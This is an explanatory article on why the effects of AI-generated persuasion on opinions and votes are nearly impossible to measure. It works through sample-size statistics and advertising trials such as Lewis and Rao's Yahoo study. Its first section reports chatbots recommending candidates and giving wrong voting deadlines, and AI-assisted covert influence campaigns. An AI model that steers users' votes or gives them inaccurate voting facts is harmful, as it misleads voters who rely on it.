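# Why the effects of mass AI-generated persuasion may be nearly impossible to measure

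## What mass AI persuasion is and how an effect on people is measured

AI-generated persuasion is text, images, audio or conversation that a generative AI system produces and that either changes what people think or do or is distributed for that purpose. The definition includes both honest argument and manipulation, partly because researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. Political campaigns, companies and governments now use it on audiences of thousands or millions. Many more people encounter it outside any campaign, when they ask a chatbot for advice.

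Researchers know a good deal about the effects of AI persuasion on a small scale and very little about its effects on a large one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists an experiment with 76,977 participants in which short exchanges with AI models shifted people's agreement with policy statements by about 12 percentage points. A 12-point swing in votes would decide almost any contested race, but nobody can say whether AI has changed the result of any election. The report found only limited systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation is widespread or effective.

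Part of that gap may be real, since people may be harder to persuade in ordinary life than in a paid study. But part of it arises because an effect can be large enough to matter politically and still be too small for any affordable study to distinguish from chance.

### The forms in use in 2026

The most visible new form of mass AI persuasion is the campaign text message written by a chatbot. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns in the US midterm elections experimented with AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Staff give a large language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The agent then records what voters care about and, in some cases, tries to change their minds.

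A person nearly always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, but most voters don't. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. The partner put the reply rate at 5–10% and said that 10–20% of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. Together, these rates imply long exchanges with 0.5–2% of recipients, which is consistent with the firm's totals. The number of campaigns doing this is unknown because the vendors' clients prefer not to talk about it. Another firm, Convos, had ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026.

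AI-generated advertising is harder to count because people can rarely tell from the finished copy whether a person or a model wrote it. CyberScoop has reported that political campaigns are using deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) of their opponents. Bengio and colleagues describe companies placing sponsored content inside AI chats and putting AI sales agents on their websites.

AI-generated persuasion also spreads through covert accounts. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, periodically bans groups of users that it links to state propaganda and publishes what it found. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham think tank whose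 campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian one shows how hard it can be to say what the AI contributed. According to Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research centre in Latin America, but much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know who was behind it.

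General assistants have by far the largest potential audience of any form of mass AI persuasion. An OpenAI product lead said on November 2, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company-research site Sacra; CTV News gave 900 million for late February. Only a small share of this use concerns elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. That is about 22 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reported that 40% of those users wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

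It is uncertain how many people are exposed to AI-generated persuasion, let alone how it affects them. In May, the newsletter caucusai estimated in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. It expected far more people to encounter AI-written election information in search results without asking for it. A survey question about "using a chatbot" may well miss those people.

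*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR the day before the midterms, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. When NPR pushed five chatbots, four produced lists of candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Separately, the firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on the logistics of voting and found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A wrong deadline can lose a candidate a vote without changing anybody's mind, so a study that measures only attitudes would miss this effect.

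### Three quantities that go by one name

When people ask how persuasive AI is, they may mean any of three things.

The "effect" of AI persuasion can mean three things. *Model persuasiveness* is how much, on average, a model changes what someone believes or does when they read its text or talk with it. Laboratory studies measure this. The *campaign effect* is the average change across everyone a campaign tried to reach, including those who deleted the message unread. The *societal effect* is the difference between what a whole population believes, buys or votes for and what it would have believed, bought or voted for if nobody had used AI to persuade.

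A chatbot's average effect on the people who talk to it can be far larger than its average effect on everyone the campaign contacts. Suppose a conversation with a campaign's chatbot raises support for a proposal by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and one recipient in a hundred has such a conversation, as in the texting firm's figures. If the other ninety-nine are unmoved, the campaign effect, averaged over all recipients, is 0.06 points.

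The effect on society can't be found just by adding up the effects of individual campaigns. Two opposing campaigns with equally good chatbots may cancel each other out. An AI-written message may also replace one that a human would have written anyway, so its effect should then be compared with that of the human's message rather than with no message. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 25,982 people in which AI-written text on policy issues moved readers by 9 points compared with no message, and human-written text moved them by 8. Replacing the human text with the AI text would therefore add only about 1 point.

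Policymakers usually care about the societal effect. A legislature considering restrictions on AI in elections wants to know how AI affects the electorate, and a model's laboratory score is useful mainly as a clue to that. An individual case can still matter on its own, since a person whom a chatbot talks out of their savings has a claim regardless of any national average. However, there is more evidence on model persuasiveness than on the other two quantities, because it is the easiest of the three to measure, and this evidence is easily mistaken for an answer to the societal question.

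### A worked example

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Taylor wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, but could not decide between two other candidates. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Taylor might have settled on Bass anyway. It is impossible to know whether the advice changed any one person's choice, because nobody can observe the same voter on the same day both with and without it.

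Researchers can compare groups, but comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is risky because they already differ in other ways, such as age. In the Pew survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, against 4% of those 50 and over. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the message, which makes the two groups about equal in age, party and everything else, apart from chance differences.

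Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 adults to two equal groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for a new library tax, and the other talks with the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the tax from 0 to 100. The average rating is 56 in the library group and 50 in the cooking group. The 6-point difference is the study's estimate of the *treatment effect*, the average difference the message makes. Because the effect is an average, some people may have moved by 30 points while most did not move at all.

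Six points could still be luck, since the lottery may have put more library lovers in one group. How much luck to expect depends on how much people differ to begin with. The *standard deviation* measures this. Here let it be 20 points in each group, which for a bell-shaped spread means that about two-thirds of people lie within 20 points of their group's average. Averages vary less than individuals do, because high and low answers partly offset each other. For two groups of N people each, the typical chance error in the difference between the averages, called the *standard error*, is

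standard error = standard deviation × √(2/N)

With N = 200, the standard error is 20 × √(2/200) = 2 points. A *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 6 points has an interval from 2 to 10 points. Effects in that range are consistent with the result, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95% of studies.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many people. In the Pew survey, the margin was 1.5 points for all 5,273 respondents but 5.7 points, nearly four times as wide, for the 427 who used chatbots for election information. Of those 427, 40% wanted help choosing a candidate, but with that margin the true share could be anywhere from about 34% to 46%.

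### How many people a study needs

Dividing the effect by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which expresses the effect in units of typical chance error:

t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

In the library study, t is 6/2 = 3. In a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction, researchers commonly conclude that an effect is real when t exceeds about 1.65. If the message does nothing, t exceeds this threshold by chance only 5% of the time. The *power* of a study is the probability that t exceeds the threshold when an effect of a given size exists. If the true effect is three standard errors, t will be around 3, give or take about 1, and will exceed 1.65 in about 91% of studies.

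Three standard errors is therefore a sensible figure for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect that a study would reliably find. Setting t to 3 and solving for N gives the number of people needed in each group:

3 = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

9 = (N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)²

N = 18 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Many textbooks use 80% power and a two-sided test instead, which turns the 18 into about 16. Little hangs on that choice. The square matters far more: half the effect needs four times the people, and a tenth of the effect needs a hundred times as many. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the rule gives:

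| True effect (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 3,200 |
| 0.6 | 20,000 |
| 0.06 | 2,000,000 |

The last row is the texting campaign from earlier, in which one recipient in a hundred had a conversation with an effect of 6 points. Two hundred people per group are enough to measure the chatbot's effect on those who talk with it. Measuring the campaign's effect on its whole audience, with the same chatbot and scale, takes two million per group. The required group size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an outcome that varies twice as much needs four times as many people. Purchases vary a great deal from person to person, which is one reason advertisers have run trials with millions of people without learning whether a campaign paid for itself.

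A study that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the library message really moves people by 2 points and the researchers still have 200 people per group. The true effect is then one standard error, and the study has a 26% chance of detecting it. About three out of four such studies would report no significant effect, even though the message works. The rest would overstate the effect by at least 60%, because an estimate has to exceed 3.3 points to be significant.

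Failing to detect an effect is thus different from showing that there is none. The confidence interval shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. If the small study gives an estimate of 1 point, its interval runs from −3 to 5, so the message may do nothing or almost as much as the original estimate of 6. A trial with 20,000 people per group has a standard error of 0.2 points. If its estimate is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5. That trial has not detected an effect either, but it has put an upper bound of half a point on it, which would be enough for some decisions. An effect as small as the texting campaign's 0.06 points would still be well inside the interval, so the trial could not distinguish it from zero.

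## Why advertising trials with millions of people give uncertain answers

Advertisers were trying to measure very small effects on very large audiences long before anyone used AI to persuade people. They also had better data than political campaigns do, because a shop can record what each customer buys, while votes are secret. Even so, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), which analysed 25 randomized trials of online display advertising (the banners and boxes on web pages), concluded that most advertisers do not know whether their advertisements pay, and that many of them cannot find out. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reached much the same conclusion.

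The two economists did much of the work at Yahoo, which showed the advertisements. Nineteen of the trials were for large US retailers and six were for financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. The median campaign cost $75,000, ran for two weeks and reached more than a million people. For the retailers, the researchers could link each person's exposure to their later spending, both online and in shops. For the financial firms, they counted new accounts.

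They wanted to know the *return on investment* (ROI), which is the profit a campaign causes minus its cost, as a percentage of the cost. The ROI is 0% if the campaign exactly pays for itself and −100% if it has no effect, since the advertiser then loses everything it spent.

### A typical campaign in numbers

Lewis and Rao explain the difficulty with a representative campaign, which they put together from the medians of the retail trials. It costs $0.14 per person, enough for somewhere between 20 and 100 advertisements each. Over the two weeks, customers spend $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75. The standard deviation is so much larger than the average because most people buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot. The retailer's gross margin is 50%, meaning that it keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. Then

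ROI = (margin × extra sales per person − cost per person) / cost per person

Suppose the retailer hopes for an ROI of 25%. It needs a gross profit of $0.14 × 1.25 = $0.175 per person, and therefore $0.35 of extra sales. That would be a 5% rise in sales, which is a large effect for some banner ads, but only 0.0047 standard deviations ($0.35/$75). In the library example, where opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of the same relative size would be less than a tenth of a point.

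With two million people in two equal groups, the expected t-statistic is

t = √(1,000,000/2) × (0.35/75) = 3.30

which is enough to detect the effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, t is 1.04 and the trial misses the effect 74% of the time. Lewis and Rao call a trial of that size "hopelessly underpowered", although it has about forty times as many participants as the Pew survey of chatbot use.

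Even the larger trial settles less than it seems to. A t-statistic of 3.30 means that the retailer can expect to learn that the advertisements did *something*. To see what it would learn about profit, take the standard error of the sales effect, which is $75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about $0.106 per person. Multiplying by the margin and dividing by the cost turns this into a standard error for the ROI:

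0.5 × 0.106 / 0.14 = 0.38, or 38 percentage points

Even if the estimate exactly matched the true return of 25%, the confidence interval would run from about −50% to +100%, so after a trial with two million people, the retailer could not tell whether it had lost half its money or doubled it.

Under the sample-size rule from the previous section, N = 18 × (standard deviation / effect)², the required sample grows quickly as the question becomes more commercial. The "effect" here is the difference in sales between the two possibilities the retailer wants to tell apart.

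| ROI values to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| +25% and −100% (no effect) | $0.35 | 830,000 |
| 0% and −100% (no effect) | $0.28 | 1.3 million |
| +50% and 0% | $0.14 | 5.2 million |
| +25% and 0% | $0.07 | 21 million |
| +10% and 0% | $0.028 | 130 million |
| +5% and 0% | $0.014 | 520 million |

A trial would need nearly every adult in the United States to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and several times the country's adult population to distinguish a 5% return. Lewis and Rao point out that even a 5% return in two weeks is more than 100% a year, far more than companies require from other investments.

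Even a precise figure for sales would not be enough to determine ROI, which also depends on the profit margin. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, use the same example and note that if the margin were 40% rather than 50%, that $0.35 of extra sales would give an ROI of zero. The 50% margin is an assumption, which the economists based on conversations with retailers and knowledge of the industry.

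### What the 25 trials could detect

The real trials varied a good deal around this example. Even after the researchers used what they knew about each customer to reduce the noise, the median standard error of the ROI was 26 points, which made the median confidence interval just over 100 points wide.

In ten of the 25 trials, the researchers could have reliably detected the effect of a campaign that broke even, so several of these companies could have found out if an advertisement had no effect. These trials are a good reason not to cite the study, as people sometimes do, as evidence that advertising does not work or that nobody can measure its effects at all.

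It was much harder to tell whether the advertisements were worth the money. Only three trials were precise enough to distinguish an ROI of 50%, which Lewis and Rao describe as a blockbuster, from zero. The median campaign would have had to be about nine times larger to do this. None of the trials could reliably distinguish an ROI of 10% from zero. The best trial would have needed about seven times as many people, the median retail trial about 62 times as many, and the median financial trial 1,241 times as many. A new account was worth around $1,000 to the financial firms, and very few people who saw the advertisements opened one, so a handful of sign-ups either way changed the result.

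The published version concludes that an informative trial can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (one person observed for one week). It also says that randomized trials "represent progress" because they bring unbiased information into a market that has little of it, a point the working paper's title rather obscured. Even an interval as wide as −50% to +100% rules out a return of 300%. Comparisons without randomization can look more precise but be much further off, because a slight difference in shopping habits between people who see an advertisement and those who don't would outweigh an effect of 35 cents.

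As a result, companies can disagree about advertising for years. Lewis and Rao compared large firms in the same industries and found that similar ones often spent very different shares of their revenue on it. For example, the online broker ETrade spent 12.6% and its competitor TD Ameritrade about a seventh of that share, though both reported the same gross margin. The economists concede that such gaps could have other causes. But if companies with customer-level sales data cannot tell whether their advertising pays, political campaigns that buy AI texting services probably don't know whether those services work. The growing number of campaigns buying them is therefore weak evidence that they do.

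### Why cheap messages are harder to evaluate

An advertisement's effect can be large enough to justify its price but too small to detect in a group of a million people, because an advertisement that costs very little needs only a very small effect to pay for itself.

Lewis and Rao give the case of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 of profit per sale. The advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Suppose that 1% of people would have bought the product anyway and that the company runs a trial with 600,000 people in each group. It expects about 6,000 purchases in the group that does not see the advertisement and 6,100 in the group that does. But the difference between two such groups typically varies by about 109 purchases through chance. The 100 extra sales would cover the campaign's $3,000 cost, but the company could not realistically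 distinguish them from chance variation. To detect them reliably, it would need 6.4 million people in each group.

The general relation is

standard error of ROI = (margin / cost per person) × standard deviation × √(2/N)

The return on investment (ROI) calculation divides by the cost per person, so cheaper campaigns have less certain returns. One retailer in the study ran two campaigns at different intensities. In the first it spent $0.11 per person, and the standard error of the estimated sales effect was about $0.22. In the second it spent $0.39, and the standard error was about $0.19. Although that was only slightly better, the standard error of the ROI fell from 57 percentage points to 15, because each person had to buy much more for the second campaign to break even, and an effect that large is easier to detect.

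It also follows that cheaper messages cost more to test. In the representative campaign, detecting a break-even effect takes 1.3 million people in each group, so the advertisements for the treated group cost about $180,000. If the message cost a tenth as much per person, the break-even effect would be a tenth as large and the trial would need a hundred times as many people, or about 130 million in each group. The messages alone would then cost $1.8 million, ten times as much as before.

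If a generative AI model can write a thousand versions of an appeal, or answer every voter who replies to a text, for much less than people would charge, then a campaign can profit from effects that were previously too small to justify the expense. Some of those effects will be far too small for any trial to detect. A company can reasonably keep sending a very cheap message on the chance that it works, but it is harder for an outsider to find out whether it does than it was when messages were expensive.

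The effects of small changes to a campaign are also hard to measure. Suppose the retailer is considering spending $0.16 per person instead of $0.14. The extra two cents would pay for themselves if they brought in four more cents of sales, but detecting a four-cent difference against a standard deviation of $75 takes about 63 million people in each group. Comparing two versions of an advertisement at the same price, such as one written by a copywriter and one by an AI model, is no easier unless one is dramatically better.

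Advertising as a whole may still have a large effect. Lewis, Rao and Reiley estimate that the average American saw about $500 worth of advertising a year, and that advertising would have to raise sales by four to six dollars per person per day for advertisers as a whole to break even. That would be a very large effect on how people live. But it would be the combined effect of thousands of campaigns, and even an intense campaign makes up only about 2% of the advertising a person sees. Many sources can therefore have a large combined influence on a population even when the effect of each one is too small to measure.

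### Whether better trials would help

Lewis and Rao found that the effects of advertising would be even harder to measure for cars, which are heavily advertised, than for most of the retailers they studied. This suggests they didn't happen to pick companies with unusually erratic sales. For a purchase that a person either makes or doesn't, with a small probability p, the standard deviation is about 1/√p times the average. If Americans buy a new car every five years and a manufacturer has 15% of the market, a given person has a 0.25% chance of buying one of its cars in a given month, and the standard deviation is 20 times the average. For most of the retailers it was about 10 times. Holidays and credit cards probably resemble cars. Lewis and Rao see similar difficulties in political advertising, but they acknowledge that small firms and new products are an exception. When hardly anyone would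 buy a product without the advertisement, there is little background noise, and the extra sales stand out.

Better targeting sometimes helps. An advertiser could run the trial only on the people most likely to respond, which raises the average effect but leaves fewer people to measure it in. Restricting a trial to a quarter of the audience halves √N, so the average effect in that quarter has to be more than twice the effect in the whole audience before the t-statistic improves. Whether the effect is that large depends on the product. The advertiser can also show the chosen people many more advertisements than usual. In both cases, the clearer answer is about a different campaign from the one the advertiser meant to run.

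A longer measurement period has an obvious attraction too, because some people will buy weeks after seeing an advertisement. But each added week brings in a further week of unrelated purchases. If purchases in different weeks are independent, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of weeks T. Going from T weeks to T + 1 multiplies it by √(1 + 1/T), which is roughly 1 + 1/(2T). For the t-statistic to rise, the total effect has to grow by a larger fraction than that, which gives the rule that Lewis and Rao derive:

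an extra week helps only if its effect exceeds half the average weekly effect so far

If an advertisement raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the average is 3.5%. Including a third week makes the effect easier to detect only if that week's effect is at least 1.75%, half that average. Advertising effects usually fade faster than that, so researchers tend to stop measuring after one to four weeks. Lewis, Rao and Reiley say these cutoffs are almost certainly wrong, because later purchases ought to count. But a trial long enough to include those purchases may be unable to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in sales.

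The most useful statistical improvement is to adjust for what people bought before the campaign. Somebody who spends $500 every month will probably do so again, and subtracting this predictable part leaves less variation to obscure the effect. Adjusting for past sales removed up to 40% of the variance in the Yahoo trials, and other researchers have removed 50% in online experiments. However, the standard error depends on the square root of the variance, so halving the variance reduces the standard error by only 29%. Doubling the number of participants would achieve the same reduction, but the median trial needed nine or 62 times as many. A tenfold reduction in the standard error would require a model that predicted 99% of the variation in individual purchases. Techniques that provide a control group without charging the advertiser for it also roughly double the size of a trial for the same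 money, so they too reduce the standard error by about 29%.

Lewis and Rao jokingly call their most extreme example the Super Bowl "Impossibility" Theorem. In this hypothetical trial, a broadcaster shows a Super Bowl commercial to a random 50 million viewers and hides it from another 50 million. No ordinary advertiser will ever run a larger trial. A company with a 50% margin could use it to tell a 10% return from a zero return only if its annual revenue were below about $3.5 billion. In a bigger company, the same extra profit is too small a fraction of normal sales to detect. But a company also needs revenue of about $2 billion to afford the commercial, on the draft's figures. The two limits seem to assume different prices for the commercial, so the narrow gap between them is only a rough guide. At twice the assumed cost per viewer, the upper limit would double. The largest advertisers would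 still be well above it, since Ford's revenue at the time, for example, was $133 billion.

Combining many trials would reduce the uncertainty. If a company ran ten independent trials, each with a standard error of 26 points, the standard error of the average ROI would be about 8 points. With a hundred trials it would be 2.6. Lewis and Rao agree that a determined company could learn the average return on its advertising this way, at perhaps $500,000 per trial, although even that would not be enough for many large advertisers. The average would also be of little use in judging any particular campaign. Such a programme needs an enormous number of users, and Lewis and Rao expected the largest web companies to gain an advantage because only they could offer advertisers tens of millions of people per group. The firms with the most users may well be the best able to measure AI persuasion too.

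### Evidence since 2015

Television provides a check because both the spending and the audiences are larger. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of advertising on sales for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods, using weekly data from more than 12,000 US shops between 2010 and 2014. The study compared the same shops in weeks with more and less advertising, allowing for seasons and national trends. The advertising was not randomized, but companies buy most television slots in bulk and long in advance, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs are partly haphazard. A second method, which compared neighbouring counties on either side of a television-market border, gave nearly the same distribution of results.

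The effects were small. For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, whereas earlier surveys of published studies had averaged more than 0.15%. For two-thirds of the brands, the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A rough calculation shows what this means for profit. The median brand spent 2.8% of its sales revenue on television advertising. With a 30% margin, one more dollar of advertising would bring back about

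0.014 × 0.30 / 0.028 = $0.15

for an ROI of −85%. Shapiro and colleagues did the calculation separately for each brand and week, and got a median of −88%.

More than 80% of the brands appeared to be spending too much on advertising at the margin. This is a more definite finding than anything in the Yahoo trials, and it shows that good data can sometimes reveal a bad investment. It was harder to tell whether a brand's advertising as a whole was better than none. Assuming the same 30% profit margin, the median ROI was −57%, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for 12% of the brands, entirely below it for 30%, and included both profit and loss for the other 58%. Even with five years of data on some of the best-selling brands in America, it remains uncertain for most of them whether the advertising paid.

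*How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, objects that the study may have missed some of the benefits, because advertising could make customers less sensitive to price and so let a brand charge more. The ROI calculations held prices fixed, so they would have left out this benefit. Some of the negative estimates may therefore be too low, which adds to the uncertainty about the true returns.

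*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined the largest set of commercial trials, 663 randomized trials that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial included 7.4 million people. Across 1,673 outcomes, from viewing a web page to making a purchase, 70% of the effects were statistically significant, nearly all of them positive. Online advertising does change people's behaviour, and trials of this size can usually detect it.

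Effects were hardest to detect in these trials on the outcomes that matter most to the advertiser. The median increase was 29% for early steps such as page views but only 5% for final steps such as purchases and registrations, and about 60% of the effects on final steps were statistically significant. Gordon and colleagues included only trials with at least a million people in the treated group and outcomes with at least 5,000 events there, which made effects easier to detect. The median effect on a final step was 0.0036 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the 0.0047 in the representative Yahoo campaign. By the rule used above, detecting an effect of that size takes 1.4 million people in each of two equal groups.

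Most of these advertisers did not use equal groups. In the typical trial, only 10% of people were in the *holdout group*, those randomly chosen not to receive the campaign. Advertisers have a reason to keep this group small, since everyone in it is a potential customer who does not see the advertisement, but a smaller group makes the comparison less precise. A trial of 7.4 million people with a 10% holdout is about as precise as one of 2.7 million people split equally. With that precision, the expected t-statistic for the median effect on a final step is 2.9, so the typical trial was just about large enough to show that the advertisements had some effect on purchases. The researchers counted whether people bought something, not how much they spent, so these results do not show whether the campaigns made money.

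Trials of advertisements meant to change beliefs also need very large samples, but they are limited by how many people answer surveys. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) combines 819 randomized trials of campaigns on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people, at just under two cents each. If an advertisement changes the mind of one person in a thousand, that is about $19 per mind changed, which a health ministry might consider worthwhile. But the researchers could measure beliefs only through surveys, and detecting a change that small, 0.1 percentage points, in a yes-or-no answer takes up to 4.5 million responses per group. Getting millions of people to answer a question is much harder for a platform than showing an advertisement to a billion.

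Even the companies with the best data report this problem. Lewis later moved to Amazon and is the first author of *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), which describes how the company now credits sales to advertisements. Amazon can randomize who sees an advertisement and observe what those people buy on its site, but the paper warns that trials can still be too imprecise to give conclusive answers. Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues reject the remedy of holding out half the audience in every trial, because advertisers would lose so many of the people they want to reach. Amazon instead uses its existing trials to calibrate statistical models that predict the effects of untested campaigns. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) adds that advertisers will not run a trial for every campaign or audience because trials take engineering work and reduce sales.

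## How small an effect on votes a trial can detect

Votes are in one respect easier to study than purchases. Spending ranges from nothing to hundreds of dollars, but a person either votes for a candidate or doesn't. If a share p of people vote for the candidate, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). This is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, when p is 50%, and only slightly less when p is 30% or 70%. An advertisement that wins the candidate an extra half a percentage point therefore has an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, roughly twice that of the representative retail campaign.

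The difficulty is that much smaller effects can decide an election. With a standard deviation of 50 points, the sample-size rule used for the retail campaigns gives:

| Effect on a candidate's share (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 |
| 0.5 | 180,000 |
| 0.15 | 2 million |
| 0.1 | 4.5 million |
| 0.05 | 18 million |

Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes out of about 3.4 million, a margin of 0.3 points. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so 5,229 switches, or 0.15% of voters, would have reversed the result. To reliably detect an effect of this size, a trial would need four million people, more than voted in the state.

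Effects in the last row of the table are plausible for AI persuasion. If a campaign's chatbot talks with 1% of its audience and changes the votes of 5% of those people, its effect on the whole audience is 0.05 percentage points.

### The secret ballot

US states keep public records of who voted, so researchers can measure turnout for millions of people without asking them anything. But nobody records whom each person voted for, so researchers have to run a survey to find out, and most people don't answer surveys.

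A trial of political advertising shows how many people a study can lose between the invitation and the final survey. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta showed invitations to 14.6 million Facebook users. About 988,000 clicked, 194,000 agreed to take part and 75,000 completed the first survey. Roughly half of those went into other experiments. Of the 36,906 in this one, 27,608 completed the final survey.

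At these rates, a trial that keeps everyone needs about 260 invitations for each completed final survey. Detecting an effect of half a point would take 360,000 completed final surveys and 94 million invitations. At the $5 and $20 that the researchers paid for the two surveys, payments would total about $9.6 million. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take more than two billion invitations, several times the country's adult population.

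Surveying people before the campaign as well as after it reduces the sample sizes needed, because most voters already know which side they are on. In the Facebook trial, the standard error was 0.008 standard deviations for attitudes to Donald Trump, against 0.021 for political knowledge, probably because people's earlier answers predicted their later opinion of Trump very well. To get the same gain from a larger sample, researchers would need about seven times as many people. But even if they could measure vote choice seven times as efficiently as the table assumes, detecting an effect of 0.1 points would still require about 650,000 survey respondents in each group.

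Another way around the secret ballot is to randomize places instead of people. Officials publish vote totals for each precinct, so a campaign can advertise in randomly chosen precincts and compare their totals with those of the rest. This avoids the survey but leaves far fewer units to compare. Trials in 853 Florida precincts and 189 Berlin postal districts produced less precise estimates than the one from the Facebook surveys.

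### Eight months of advertisements to persuadable voters

In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Trump and for Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. To find out what the advertisements achieved, it withheld them from a randomly chosen group of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compares turnout among the 1,711,547 voters Acronym targeted with turnout among the 287,735 in the holdout group. A statistical model had scored all of them as neither firmly for Trump nor firmly against him.

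Facebook could match only 60% of the targeted voters to accounts. Over eight months, the average matched person received 754 ad impressions, about three a day. Acronym's trial therefore tested a whole campaign, whereas campaign professionals had long complained that trials tested trivial doses. One pollster compared those trials to a health study in which one group eats a single potato chip.

Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjustment, the estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12 and a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected was therefore 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 points.

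Although the trial included two million people, it was only about as precise as a simple comparison of 700,000 people split evenly, because Acronym held out just 14% of them and the odds of being held out differed between demographic groups. The estimate also averages in the 40% of people whom Facebook could not match. If only the matched voters responded, the smallest detectable effect on them was about 0.6 points.

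Even so, the trial gives an upper bound on the effect on turnout. Acronym spent about $2.68 per targeted voter. If it raised turnout by 0.17 points, the top of the interval, each additional voter cost about $1,600. A campaign that only wanted more people to vote could conclude that this was a poor way to do it.

Acronym wanted more people to vote for Biden, but the trial measured turnout, and Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on vote choice. If the advertisements had persuaded thousands of Trump voters to switch to Biden, turnout would have stayed the same and the trial would have found no effect.

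They did find a hint of an effect on who voted. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among the voters who leaned most towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned most towards Trump, a difference of 0.7 points. If the true difference were zero, 3.6% of trials would still show one at least this large (P = 0.036). Among a million targeted voters split evenly between these two groups, 2,000 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners would vote. If leaners always voted as they leaned, Biden would gain 3,500 net votes at about $770 each.

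The true difference may well be smaller than 0.7 points. The estimate's standard error was about 0.33 points, so the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, and significant estimates from underpowered comparisons tend to be too large. The researchers had planned comparisons by age, gender, race, party and the closeness of the state. They added the comparison by Trump support because party registration was missing for 72% of the voters, after seeing data on early voting but before seeing final turnout. With six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26%.

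The difference was larger in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favour, while for in-person voting it was 0.3 points in Trump's favour. The researchers describe this result as exploratory. The advertisements may have led some Biden leaners to vote earlier than they otherwise would have.

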